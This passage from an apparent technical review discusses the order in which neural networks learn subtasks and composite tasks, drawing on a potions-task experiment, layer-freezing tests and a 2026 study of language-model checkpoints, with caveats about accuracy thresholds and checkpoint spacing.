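When the examples left out a pair of potions, only about 7% of runs completed the last stage. The learning curves come from the run that converged earliest for each seed, so they describe successful runs rather than typical ones. In failed runs with five potions per example, P(C | A∩B) sometimes rose before P(B | A), again apparently because the network relied on rewards.

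As a causal test, Saha and colleagues froze single layers at different points in training. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage often delayed or prevented the later stages. This shows that these layers still have to change after the first stage, but not that the network needs one stage to learn the next.

### Composite tasks in language models

Language models also usually learn the parts of a combined task before the combination. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of open models on simple tasks and on combinations of them, such as putting a verb into its -ing form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models reached the required accuracy on the combination no earlier than on its parts. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both.

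A fixed accuracy threshold favours this order even if the parts aren't prerequisites. For example, a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time, so with a threshold of 80% it passes on the parts but fails on the combination. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, so some of the 54 cases may be ties.

The order was similar across models trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also finds that the broad order in which a model learns individual examples stays the same when the training mixture changes. Ramesh and colleagues' datasets differ far more from each other, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with these findings. One of their datasets consists almost entirely of single functions, while the random chains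 include hardly any. Collections of ordinary text probably never differ that much in their share of simple examples.
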